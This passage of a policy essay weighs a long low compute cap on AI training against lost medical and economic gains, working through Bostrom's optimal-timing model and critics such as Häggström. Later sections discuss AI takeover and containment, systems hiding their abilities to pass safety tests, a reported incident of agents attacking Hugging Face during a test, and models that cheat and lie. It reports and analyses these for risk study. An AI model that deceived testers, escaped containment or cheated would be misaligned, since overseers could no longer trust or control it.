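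Anthropic's next finding was tested further in the laboratory. It concerns vaults, barrel-shaped particles in animal cells whose purpose biologists have been unable to explain since 1986. Claude helped search 15 billion proteins for relatives of the main vault protein and found some in bacteria and their viruses, as Qubit reported in *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026). Researchers then produced 15 of these proteins, and seven assembled into vault-like particles. The biochemist Edward Marcotte considered the laboratory proof the real advance, because earlier work had already hinted at the bacterial proteins. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and advises the project, found it hard to say how much of the credit belongs to Claude and how much to Anthropic's money.

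Neither finding comes close to the tenfold speed-up that Amodei predicts, but he predicts it for a more capable system than any of these. The new enzymes will provide a better test. If someone turns them into a working tool within two or three years, compared with the 25 that CRISPR took, his forecast will look much stronger. It would also help if OpenAI ran one of its 2025 models on the same 4,000 problems, because the difference between the two scores would show how much of the mathematics required training above the cap.

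### Two growth forecasts and a worked example

Economists disagree even more widely than biologists. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, gives a low figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimates that AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the American economy and that firms could profitably hand over about 23% of those within ten years, or a little under 5% of all tasks. If AI lowers the cost of those tasks by about 15%, productivity rises by about 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07% a year.

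Epoch AI's GATE model produces far higher growth. In it, investment buys computing power, which lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for still more computing power. As AI comes to do nearly all tasks, the economy stops depending on the number of human workers, and growth rises well above any historical rate.

The two forecasts differ mainly in the share of tasks that AI does. If AI did 5% of all tasks at no cost, total costs would fall by only 5%, because people would still have to do the rest. If it did every task, including AI research, this limit would not apply. A cap would preserve most of Acemoglu's small gain, since he based it on tools that existed by early 2024, but it would eliminate nearly all of the growth in GATE.

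The effects seen so far are closer to Acemoglu's forecast. McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that the share of firms seeing any effect of AI on operating profit had stayed at 37%, although many more large firms were using AI agents widely. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads had not risen to match. Apparently programmers are writing much more code, but review, testing and demand limit how much of it is released and used.

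These figures are a weaker guide to future losses than they appear. McKinsey's 37% counts firms regardless of how much they gained, so it would stay the same if every one of those firms doubled its gains. If later models could also review and test the code, the queue would shrink. An AI that does half of a job may add little to output until it can do the other half, and then add a great deal. The observations fit a small loss in the first years of a cap, but they don't rule out a very large one later.

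To show the range of possible losses, this calculation assumes that the world's yearly output is $100 trillion, a round number somewhat below the real one. It ignores all growth except the extra growth that a cap would prevent, so output under a cap stays flat. Each year's extra growth is assumed to arrive at the start of the year. The calculation leaves out inflation, the cost of enforcement and any harm that AI might do.

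The low case applies Acemoglu's 0.07% a year to the whole world and assumes that half of it needs models above the cap. Half is probably generous to the objection, given which tools he had in mind. The high case starts from Amodei's "dream scenario", in which poorer countries grow by 20% a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. It includes only the 10% from technology, but extends that to the whole world and assumes that it starts immediately and that a cap would prevent all of it.

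| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Growth lost per year | 0.035% | 10% |
| Loss in the first year | $35 billion | $10 trillion |
| Loss in the tenth year | $350 billion | $159 trillion |
| Total over ten years | $1.9 trillion | $753 trillion |

With a world population of eight billion, the loss in the tenth year is about $44 a person in the low case and $20,000 in the high case. The high total is roughly 390 times the low one, so an average of the two would not be very useful.

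The high case also depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives. If it arrived after five years, the total loss over the decade would fall from $753 trillion to $172 trillion. But even a 1% chance of losing $753 trillion is an expected loss of about $7.5 trillion, four times the whole loss in the low case. An objector therefore only needs to show that explosive growth has some reasonable chance of happening, even if it is unlikely.

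A supporter of the cap can answer that this chance has to be the chance that powerful AI both arrives within ten years and stays under control. The example leaves out the futures in which it arrives and does not stay under control, which the cap is meant to prevent. Raising the odds of early arrival increases the estimate of lost growth, but it also makes the danger more pressing.

### Who would pay

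A worldwide total also doesn't show how the losses would be distributed. When the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, smaller companies objected that it would protect the leading ones. David Bellamy, of the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, thinks his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, he warned that whoever has the strongest model when a freeze begins would dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, expected that locked-out rivals would have to sell themselves to a leading company or close.

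The smaller companies' complaint is stronger against MIRI's low cap than against most other limits. If the cap were above the frontier, the leaders would have to stop at the limit while companies like Bellamy's caught up. But under MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, the leaders would keep models that took hundreds of times as much computation to train, and no competitor could lawfully train a similar one.

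Smaller companies could still build on open-weight models, within the post-training limit, and governments could control prices or make the leaders license their models to competitors, though these are only partial remedies. If the leaders charged more, much of the money would move from customers to shareholders, which is unfair to the customers but isn't a loss to the world as a whole. The loss would come from people who stopped using AI because of the price, and from improvements that companies didn't make because they lacked competition.

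On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, as CBS News reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying users across the country. None of the companies had responded by the next day. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the subscribers accept that a company may slow down on its own or ask the government for regulation. They object to a private deal, so a cap imposed by law would not raise the same complaint, even though subscribers would lose the same improvements.

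Patients with rare diseases might lose more than most from a cap. Managing a drug project costs a company about the same whether the drug will treat a thousand people or a million, so companies tend to choose drugs that will treat more people. If AI lets one person run such a project, as at Mithril, developing drugs for small groups of patients becomes commercially worthwhile. A cap would limit these patients to the help that existing models can provide.

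Poorer countries have the most to gain in Amodei's scenario. He puts income per head at about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Ten years of 20% annual growth would multiply the African figure by six, to about $12,400, if the population stayed the same. On the common assumption that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, a dollar is also worth about 37 times as much to someone on $2,000 as to someone on $75,000. A modest loss of world output could therefore be serious if it fell mainly on the poor.

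Amodei is much less confident about growth in poor countries than about biology, because corruption and weak institutions hold it back. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits would reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and he warns that automation could make it harder for countries without much industry to develop. Many existing treatments also haven't reached everyone. Delivering them would save lives with or without a cap, because it requires no new model.

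The risks of faster AI would also fall on people who would not gain from it. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* criticises Amodei for leaving out consent, and makes the same criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose calculations of life expectancy mostly favour building superintelligence early. Haggstrom thinks nobody should build it unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees, however large the expected benefits.

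A defender of faster development could also demand consent for a cap, since patients who might have lived have not agreed to wait. This demand is somewhat weaker, because most people think it worse to expose someone to a new danger than to withhold a possible cure. But that difference may not matter to a dying patient whose only chance could be an early, risky attempt.

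## Weighing deaths during a delay against the risk of catastrophe

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a superintelligence would have prevented all these deaths, a cap that delayed it by ten years would allow about 620 million of them. If it would have killed everyone, the same cap would save eight billion people.

The deaths during a delay can be roughly compared with the risk of catastrophe by counting expected deaths. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million, about as many as die in fifteen months. By this measure, a ten-year delay is justified if it lowers the risk by about eight percentage points. The calculation favors the objection, because it assumes that a superintelligence would be ready on the day the delay began and would prevent every death from then on. It therefore counts deaths that the cap did not cause, those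 that occur before anyone could have built a superintelligence.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts years of life instead of deaths, and its results are much less favourable to a long delay.

### The comparison with risky surgery

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI called their book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares building superintelligence to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some opponents do. Without the operation, the patient will probably die within months. The operation could kill them, but if it works they gain many healthy years. They could also wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first.

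His simplest model offers a choice between launching a superintelligence today and never launching one. People alive now have about 40 years left on average, which he gets by subtracting the median age of a little over 30 from a life expectancy of 73. He assumes that a successful launch would cure ageing and lower everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when

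(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any x below about 97%. The limit is so high because 1,400 is 35 times 40. If success added only 20 years to the 40 people can expect now, the limit would fall to 33%. If life after success were also twice as good as life today, the limit would be 67%.

The 97% limit therefore depends on everyone getting a cure for ageing. In the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that the treatment might reach only billionaires. Even if one person in a hundred got it and the rest lived the usual 40 more years, the average would be about 54 years and the limit would fall to about 25%.

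Another reader pointed out that, under this test, a 97% chance of everyone dying counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second bargain horrible, yet the first is arguably worse, since it would probably leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom replied that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable", since the test shows only that life expectancy goes up and leaves out fairness, among other things. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would treat survivors and victims very unequally. Both replies seem reasonable, but they rely on factors that the model leaves out.

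### How long waiting pays

People could also wait while researchers make a launch safer. To find the best waiting time, Bostrom assumes that people die at a yearly rate m0 before a successful launch and at a lower rate m1 after it. He also assumes that the probability p that a launch kills everyone falls at a steady rate k as safety research advances.

Suppose that people who could launch today wait one more year. Each of them gains about one year of ordinary life. The risk drops by roughly kp, which adds 1,400 × kp expected years for each person. But a fraction m0 of them die during the year, and each of those loses a chance of 1 − p at 1,400 more years. Waiting pays as long as

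1 + 1,400 × kp > 1,400 × m0 × (1 − p).

Since m1 is 1/1,400, dividing by 1,400 and rearranging gives the level of risk at which waiting stops paying:

p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + k).

With an annual death rate of m0 = 1/40 and a risk of catastrophe that falls at a rate of k = 0.1 a year, waiting a year when the risk is 50% gains 71 expected years of life per person and loses 17.5. When the risk is 10%, waiting gains 15 and loses 31.5. The gain and loss balance at a risk of about 19%, and a risk that starts at 50% takes about 9.5 years to fall that far.

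If safety research is ten times slower (k = 0.01), waiting is worthwhile only while the risk of catastrophe is above about 69%. A risk of 95% takes about 31 years to fall to that level. A risk of 50% is already below it, so the best choice is to launch at once, despite that chance of killing everyone, because each year of waiting would lower the risk by only half a percentage point while 2.5% of people died.

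The first appendix of Bostrom's paper has the same rule, written as a waiting time:

t = (1/k) × ln(p0 × (m0 + k) / (m0 − m1)),

where p0 is the starting risk and ln is the natural logarithm. His table uses yearly percentages, and a fall of 10% a year corresponds to k = 0.105, so it shows 9.4 years where the calculation above gives 9.5. It also shows 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year. A reader who rebuilt the model found that this should be about 31.4, and the formula agrees.

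The longest justified wait depends heavily on the starting risk. If that risk is 50%, no rate of progress (k) justifies waiting more than about ten years. The limit rises to about twenty years at 80% and about 32 years at 95%. MIRI's team thinks its halt could last for decades, which on these assumptions would be justified only if the starting risk were roughly 80% or more.

However, the model's death rate is too high for deciding whether to wait another year, which depends on how many people will die in that year. A rate of 1/40 in a world of eight billion people means 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Bostrom chose it because it gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it spreads the deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are fairly young and won't die for decades. At the real rate of about 0.8%, with k = 0.1, waiting is worthwhile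 until the risk falls to about 6.5%, which takes 20 years from a start of 50%. The best wait is probably somewhat shorter than that, because today's population would age during the delay and die faster. Still, a more realistic death rate makes a delay of well over a decade much easier to justify, even for someone who cares only about people alive now.

### Discounting, risk aversion and the worst off

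Bostrom also tests what happens if people value a year of life less the further away it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life 23 years away counts half as much as one now. This shrinks the 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33 and the 40 years to about 18, so the limit in the go/no-go test falls from 97% to 44%.

He next supposes that life after success is twice as good as life now, which makes an early launch more attractive. Finally, he adds risk aversion by counting each extra year slightly less than the one before. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

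The table shows the best waiting time in four cases, with the 31.4 corrected. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 95% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | No wait | 31.4 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 92.9 years |
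| And life twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait | 44.2 years |
| And risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 46.3 years |

When safety research is fairly fast, these choices change the answer by a few years. When it is slow, they can change the answer from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. For nearly everyone now alive, a 93-year wait would amount to never launching. Launching after one of the shorter waits would still be dangerous. After the 8.4-year wait in the bottom row, the launch would have a 21% chance of killing everyone.

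Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the wait further. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and many of them can't wait for better odds. He gives no figures for this, but the formula shows how far interests differ. With k = 0.1, a patient with a 10% chance of dying each year should want a launch once the risk falls to about 50%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that success would bring, so an early launch wouldn't make her any safer. She should wait for as long as she stays that healthy, unless she expects life after a successful launch to be much better.

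One objection to this conclusion is that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from further years. On this view, the young have the stronger claim, and the best wait is longer. Bostrom thinks people find this plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch would remove. He cites a study that asked hospital patients over 80 how much of their last year they would trade for excellent health. Over two-thirds would trade no more than a month.

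The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't settle who the worst off are. If a launch fails, the worst off are surely the children who die in it, who will have had far shorter lives than the patients who wanted to hurry. A supporter of the cap could therefore also appeal to priority for the worst off.

### Whether future generations count

All these results assume a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live later, so on that view extinction is much worse than eight billion deaths.

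Bostrom is best known for work on the impersonal side. His new paper summarizes his *Astronomical Waste* (2003) as showing that even very long delays to technology can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk, the risk of extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects.

If the formula is changed so that the only goal is humanity's survival, individual deaths during the wait no longer matter, but other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, still do. Suppose, for illustration, that these dangers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year. With k = 0.1, waiting is then better until the risk from AI falls to about 1%, which takes 39 years from a start of 50%. With k = 0.01, the best wait is 170 years, whereas the basic person-affecting model favours launching at once. If the other dangers were ten times as large, the 39-year wait would shrink to 17 years, because a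 superintelligence that protected humanity against them would be worth having sooner.

Several readers criticized the choice of view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in the discussion under it. One wrote that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to stake everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. He added that people alive today care about the future, so even a view that counts only their wishes should give the future weight. Almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died.

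Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible mixture, and that philosophers can usefully work out what each part implies. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people, since they leave large debts behind and spend far more on present consumption than on problems like nuclear waste. Another reader defended the person-affecting view more strongly, arguing that if the interests of 10^23 possible people count fully, the interests of everyone now alive become negligible, which he found a ghastly way to think about living people.

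We can judge a cap without settling this dispute, because even a modest concern for the future changes the answer a lot. The reader who corrected Bostrom's table also recalculated it for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, someone who cares only about their own lifespan would wait eight months, when the risk is about 19%, and could expect 1,120 more years of life. Someone willing to give up a tenth of those years, leaving 1,008, would wait 11 years, when the risk is about 6%. Every wait in the basic table grew to at least four years.

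Many parents would accept a somewhat shorter life so that their grandchildren could live, so the basic model probably understates how long most people would want to wait.

### What people want, and who decides

Olle Häggström, the mathematician who demands majority consent, also objects that Bostrom ignores what people want. He thinks that if someone asked an ordinary person what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, they would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, and would most likely find the question absurd. An advocate of early launch could reply that people are confused about their own interests, but Häggström rejects this as paternalism that risks killing everyone.

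He has no survey to support this guess, and people's answers might change if they were dying. But the burden of proof seems to fall on anyone who uses the 97% to argue about policy, because the model depends on a willingness to gamble that nobody has observed in people. Even the risk aversion in the bottom row of the table comes from studies of ordinary medical choices, which don't involve lifespans of 1,400 years or the deaths of everyone else.

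In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. No country has held such an election. He doesn't require each person's consent, as medicine does for an operation, because if every person on Earth could veto a technology, hardly any large project would go ahead.

Bostrom has not answered Häggström directly in these exchanges, but he has responded to readers who raised similar points. He agreed that in the surgery example the patient presumably makes the final decision. He was studying how the options would affect people, which is useful whoever chooses, and he expects that the actual decision will not be especially legitimate. He also pointed out that grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want to hurry for their grandparents'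 sake, so these preferences could roughly cancel out. In the paper, he denies that the analysis supports any particular policy by itself, partly because real pauses can go wrong in many ways.

Häggström is also impatient with the paper's statement that it adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later. He calls this "a kind of deniability clause" and insists that Bostrom take responsibility for what he chose to publish first. The thought of the paper reaching policymakers gives him nightmares. The complaint is fair, but it concerns Bostrom's priorities and the paper's possible influence, and gives no reason to think the calculation is wrong.

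### Longer lives without superintelligence

Bostrom accepts that the argument for hurrying weakens if medicine can extend life without superintelligence. If people became confident that such medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching a superintelligence, because the risk of dying during those 50 years would be lower than the risk over ten years at present rates.

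Even a much smaller improvement would lengthen the best wait. If ordinary medicine halved the model's death rate, from 1/40 to 1/80 a year, the best wait starting from a 50% risk with k = 0.1 would rise from 9.5 years to about 15.6.

Some readers complained that Bostrom builds detailed scenarios for progress in AI safety but never estimates how likely such progress is. One suggested cryonics, which means freezing people who have died in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If it works, people who die during a delay might not be lost. Bostrom replied that current methods may already preserve people well enough, but that hardly anyone signs up and the social obstacles look formidable. He thought people would accept anti-ageing drugs more readily, but noted that progress on them has been slow. He gave no probabilities for either.

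How long a low cap should last depends partly on its exemptions. The draft agreement would leave most biology models legal and allow exemptions for larger ones, so research on ageing could continue with narrow AI. If inspectors granted those exemptions freely, fewer people would die during the delay, and the cap could reasonably last longer. If they refused most of them, the cap would block some of the research that could reduce those deaths, as well as superintelligence. Supporters of a long halt therefore have a strong reason to favour generous exemptions for medical AI, apart from winning over critics.

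### Growth against the risk of extinction

Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from income instead of lifespan in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In Bostrom's summary of the model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. If AI also lowers death rates, the planner should accept much more risk in total.

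The extinction risk worth accepting depends heavily on how much people value extra income, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that a year of life at today's income is worth 5 points, and that AI would make everyone about a thousand times richer, which takes ten doublings. If every doubling adds half a point, a year of life becomes worth 10 points, and people should accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. If instead the first doubling adds half a point and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds one point, and the limit stays below 17% however rich people become.

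An earlier paper by Jones and Robert Hall gives a reason to take the second case seriously. As societies get richer, further consumption adds less and less to people's lives, while extra years of life keep most of their value, so people spend a growing share of their income on health. A rich country should therefore be more reluctant than a poor one to risk its survival for growth. But in an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, faster growth could make humanity safer in the long run, because it would sooner be rich enough to spend heavily on protection.

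The $753 trillion loss in the previous section's high case is a weaker argument for risking extinction than its size suggests, because much of that money would go to people who were already becoming rich. A cure for ageing is a stronger argument because it would multiply the years people live. The objection that a cap gives up too much would probably be more convincing if it focused more on medicine and poverty and less on world output.

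Jones's yearly risk may also be more realistic than Bostrom's single launch, because companies release one model after another, and each could carry some danger. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has said he would accept up to a 2% chance that AI development causes human extinction. If companies treated 2% as acceptable for each new model, Häggström warns, the risks would add up, and by the 35th release humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

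### What sudden takeover changes

In Bostrom's model, a failed launch kills everyone at once, with no chance to correct anything, so the possibility of a sudden takeover can't make failure any worse. It can affect the result only by changing the starting risk p or the rate k at which that risk falls.

Bostrom notes that if a takeover might leave some people alive, people could tolerate an even higher chance of a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Some readers worried instead that survivors might live in permanent servitude or worse, and would rather have died. The model leaves out both possibilities.

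Someone who expects AI accidents to come one at a time, with a chance to repair the damage after each, might put p, the risk of universal death, at 5%. If they came to believe that the first serious accident could kill everyone, they might raise it to 50%. With k = 0.1, that change would lengthen the best wait from zero to 9.5 years.

But the same belief is also a reason to expect slower progress. Airlines became safe largely because investigators could study crashes, and nobody could study a sudden takeover afterwards. If k were 0.02 instead of 0.1, waiting would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 54%, so a 50% risk would again justify no wait. This implies that the less researchers can learn, the sooner people should gamble, which seems backwards. The reason is that the model counts only people alive now, who would die during a long wait without seeing the risk fall much. If the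 goal is humanity's survival, and other dangers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending it each year, the same slow progress would justify waiting about 118 years. The choice between the two ethical views therefore matters more if a takeover would be sudden.

The rule also requires people to know when the risk has fallen far enough. In one version of his model, Bostrom adds safety tests that a dangerous system tends to fail. He starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. If a system passed one test, the average would drop to about 20%. This assumes the system doesn't try to pass. Häggström argues that developers can't trust a test if the system is clever enough to recognise it and hide what it can do or wants to do. If every dangerous system could do that, the average would stay at 50% after a pass. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once a finished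 system exists to study, but studying it would be dangerous if it could take over during the tests.

It is best never to launch if the risk of catastrophe is above 97% and safety research makes no progress, because launching would then shorten people's lives on average. At a 99% risk, for example, launching gives them an expected 14 years instead of 40. With 3% discounting, the threshold falls to 44%.

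Without discounting, even very slow progress on safety makes it better to launch superintelligence after a long wait than never to launch it. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 99% and falls by just 0.1% a year, it is best to launch after 58 years. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon, but they also seem to want it eventually. They suggest that genetically engineered geniuses might one day be able to build it safely.

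## Checking whether a higher or shorter cap would lose less

A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP that lasted for decades would give up many of AI's benefits for the sake of safety, and critics can suggest alternatives that would give up fewer. Governments could set the limit higher, or they could let companies continue training until their systems were nearly dangerous and stop them then.

### A limit a thousand times higher

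Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* would both ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP, which would avoid much of the loss in the first years. A genomics institute could train a successor to the large Evo 2 model without an exemption. With a licence, a company could repeat Grok 4's training run of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

A cap of 10^27 FLOP leaves much less room for methods to improve than a cap of 10^24 FLOP. A run at the lower cap would match Grok 4's, which caused no catastrophe, only if methods became 500 times as efficient. That would take almost six years at the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI uses. A run at the higher cap would already exceed Grok 4's with today's methods.

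Restrictions on research would slow this improvement under either limit. If they cut it to 20% a year, a run of fixed size would need nearly 13 years to become ten times as effective, instead of about two years at the threefold pace. A supporter of the cap who trusts the research rules could therefore probably accept a limit well above 10^24. Someone who distrusts them would expect the low limit to keep new models from passing Grok 4 for only about six years, far short of the decades that MIRI has in mind.

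### Pausing once the system exists

Bostrom would rather change the timing. He advises developers to move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then hold it back for a while before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom's reason is that safety research may not progress at a steady rate. In what he calls Phase 1, before the system exists, researchers have to study weaker predecessors and guess which methods will carry over. Phase 2 begins when somebody has a system they could deploy. Researchers can then run it under restraint, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects a "safety windfall" then, with very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. After that he expects several years at roughly the old pace, followed by very slow progress.

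Suppose that a finished system has a 50% chance of killing everyone if its owner launches it at once. Three months of study cut the risk to 30%, another year cuts it to 15%, and after that it falls by 10% a year. By the rule in the previous section, when the risk is falling at 10% a year, waiting no longer benefits people alive now once the risk is below about 19%. The best launch time for them is therefore after fifteen months, compared with nine and a half years if the risk fell by 10% a year throughout.

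In Bostrom's calculations, which add discounting and risk aversion, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. In some scenarios, it is even better to hurry through Phase 1 to get the benefits sooner. In one of these, the system would normally take five years to build, and the best choice is to launch it after 1.3 years.

The pause is short partly because the model uses an inflated death rate. At the real rate, it would be best to wait until the risk fell to about 6.5%. The pause in the example would then grow from fifteen months to almost ten years, provided that safety research continued at its slower pace for that long.

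In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei makes a milder request, that the industry slow down enough to gain an extra year or two for safety work. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposes outside evaluators who work inside the companies, industry coordination, and international cooperation. Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI pledged to do the same, and by November it had evaluators that Zvi's *AI #195* described as "somewhat embedded".

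How much an extra two years would help depends on when they come. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, two years bring it down to 41%. If the two years come during the windfall and the risk halves each year, it falls to 12.5%. Amodei's proposal gives up far less than a low cap, but it would be a poor trade if companies used the extra time too early and then rushed through the months when they could learn most.

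Competition also limits how long anyone can wait. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its lead doing safety work, because this needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, and the pause in the example lasts fifteen months.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, treats such a pause as a fallback. His first choice is a global pause that he hopes would last decades. If nobody can arrange one in time, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to stop together for as long as their joint lead allows, perhaps six months or only two. They would spend that time on alignment research, using AI systems close to superintelligence. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but can't think of a better one for that situation.

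Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends the idea of one company pausing earlier and on its own. The company could resume training if nobody followed, and in the meantime its staff could work on alignment and products. He admits that it may be hard to get companies to commit to this, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals would do.

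A late pause long enough to collect the whole windfall would therefore probably need a treaty as well. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that the biggest data centres were idle. Governments would have to prepare those inspections well in advance, so a late pause saves less diplomatic work than it seems to.

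### Studying a system that could take over

Scher and colleagues reply that a pause has to come before anyone trains the dangerous system. Waiting also makes the pause harder to enforce, because chips spread to more places every year and governments that come to see AI's strategic value may build large secret facilities. Scher and colleagues think such facilities probably don't exist yet.

Their objection is most serious if a sudden takeover is possible, because people get the windfall only if the system stays under control while they study it. In the example, half of finished systems are dangerous at first. If half the dangerous ones escaped before researchers fixed them, building and studying the system would carry a 25% chance of killing everyone, and no later work could reduce that.

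The table compares a late pause with an early one. In the early pause, researchers work on weaker models until the risk is low enough, and only then build and launch the system. The table gives the chance that a person alive today lives until the launch and survives it. The early pause assumes that the risk falls by 10% a year throughout, and each pause ends when waiting longer would no longer help.

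| Yearly death rate | Late pause, no escapes | Late pause, half of dangerous systems escape | Early pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, as in Bostrom's model | 82% | 65% | 64% |
| 0.8%, the real rate | 87% | 67% | 80% |

If nothing escapes, the late pause is better at either death rate. At the real rate, the early pause becomes better once more than about 18% of dangerous systems would escape. These numbers are rough. They ignore the ageing of the population, which favours the early pause a little because that pause lasts 20 years at the real death rate. But they show that the two sides disagree about containment. Someone who recommends a late pause has to believe that laboratories could contain at least four out of five systems capable of killing everyone.

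An incident in July 2026 gives some reason to doubt the late pause. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, the kind of work that would fill Phase 2. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. That week's delay is long if a system can take over suddenly. A defender of the late pause can answer that those agents were far weaker than a superintelligence, that OpenAI did contain them, and that everyone learned something about containment. But people could learn from the incident only because it was survivable.

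A late pause also requires somebody to recognise the right moment. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes three abilities: making AI safer, judging its risks, and holding development back. A low cap relies mostly on holding development back, while a late pause also requires judging the risks well, and early enough to act. In a Time essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

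The moment could also be close. Zvi wrote in November 2026 that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued. If they do, even a government that wanted a late pause would have to start preparing now. *AI pause the case for ASAP* is surely right that nobody can "pause on a dime", because passing laws, setting up inspections and shutting down training runs all take time, and development would continue in the meantime.

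Some critics worry instead about pausing too soon. Bostrom fears that people would think an early pause had been pointless and would refuse a later one that mattered more. *AI pause the case for ASAP* suggests the reverse, that a first pause would make another more likely. Experience with calls for a pause fits the second view somewhat better. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No laboratory did so and no catastrophe followed, yet by September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slower pace. However, a failed request takes nothing away from the public, and a pause that took away jobs or medicines might cause more of the backlash Bostrom expects.

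Governments could also use a trigger other than training FLOP. In *Open Thread 462*, Alexander supports a proposal in California to cap the speed of automated AI research. This would target the process that Scher and colleagues fear most without restricting large models for medicine or mathematics. So far the cap is only a vague possibility on the governor's list of recommendations. Inspectors would also have to measure how fast AI was improving AI, which is harder than counting operations.

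### Whether a low cap would slow safety research

Supporters of a low cap need safety research to succeed while the cap is in force, but nobody could train a new frontier model for researchers to study. In Bostrom's terms, the world would stay in Phase 1, perhaps in a slower version of it.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, it reaches 10% after 16 years. If the cap slowed safety research to half that pace, reaching 10% would take 32 years. The limit chosen to make the halt safe would then have doubled the halt's length and increased the losses from it.

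The size of this effect would depend on whether researchers have run out of things to learn from existing models, and they seem not to have. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still get past the safeguards of leading models fairly easily, and that models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. Researchers could study these problems for years on existing models. They would also have more time with each model, since a new one now tends to replace the old one within months.

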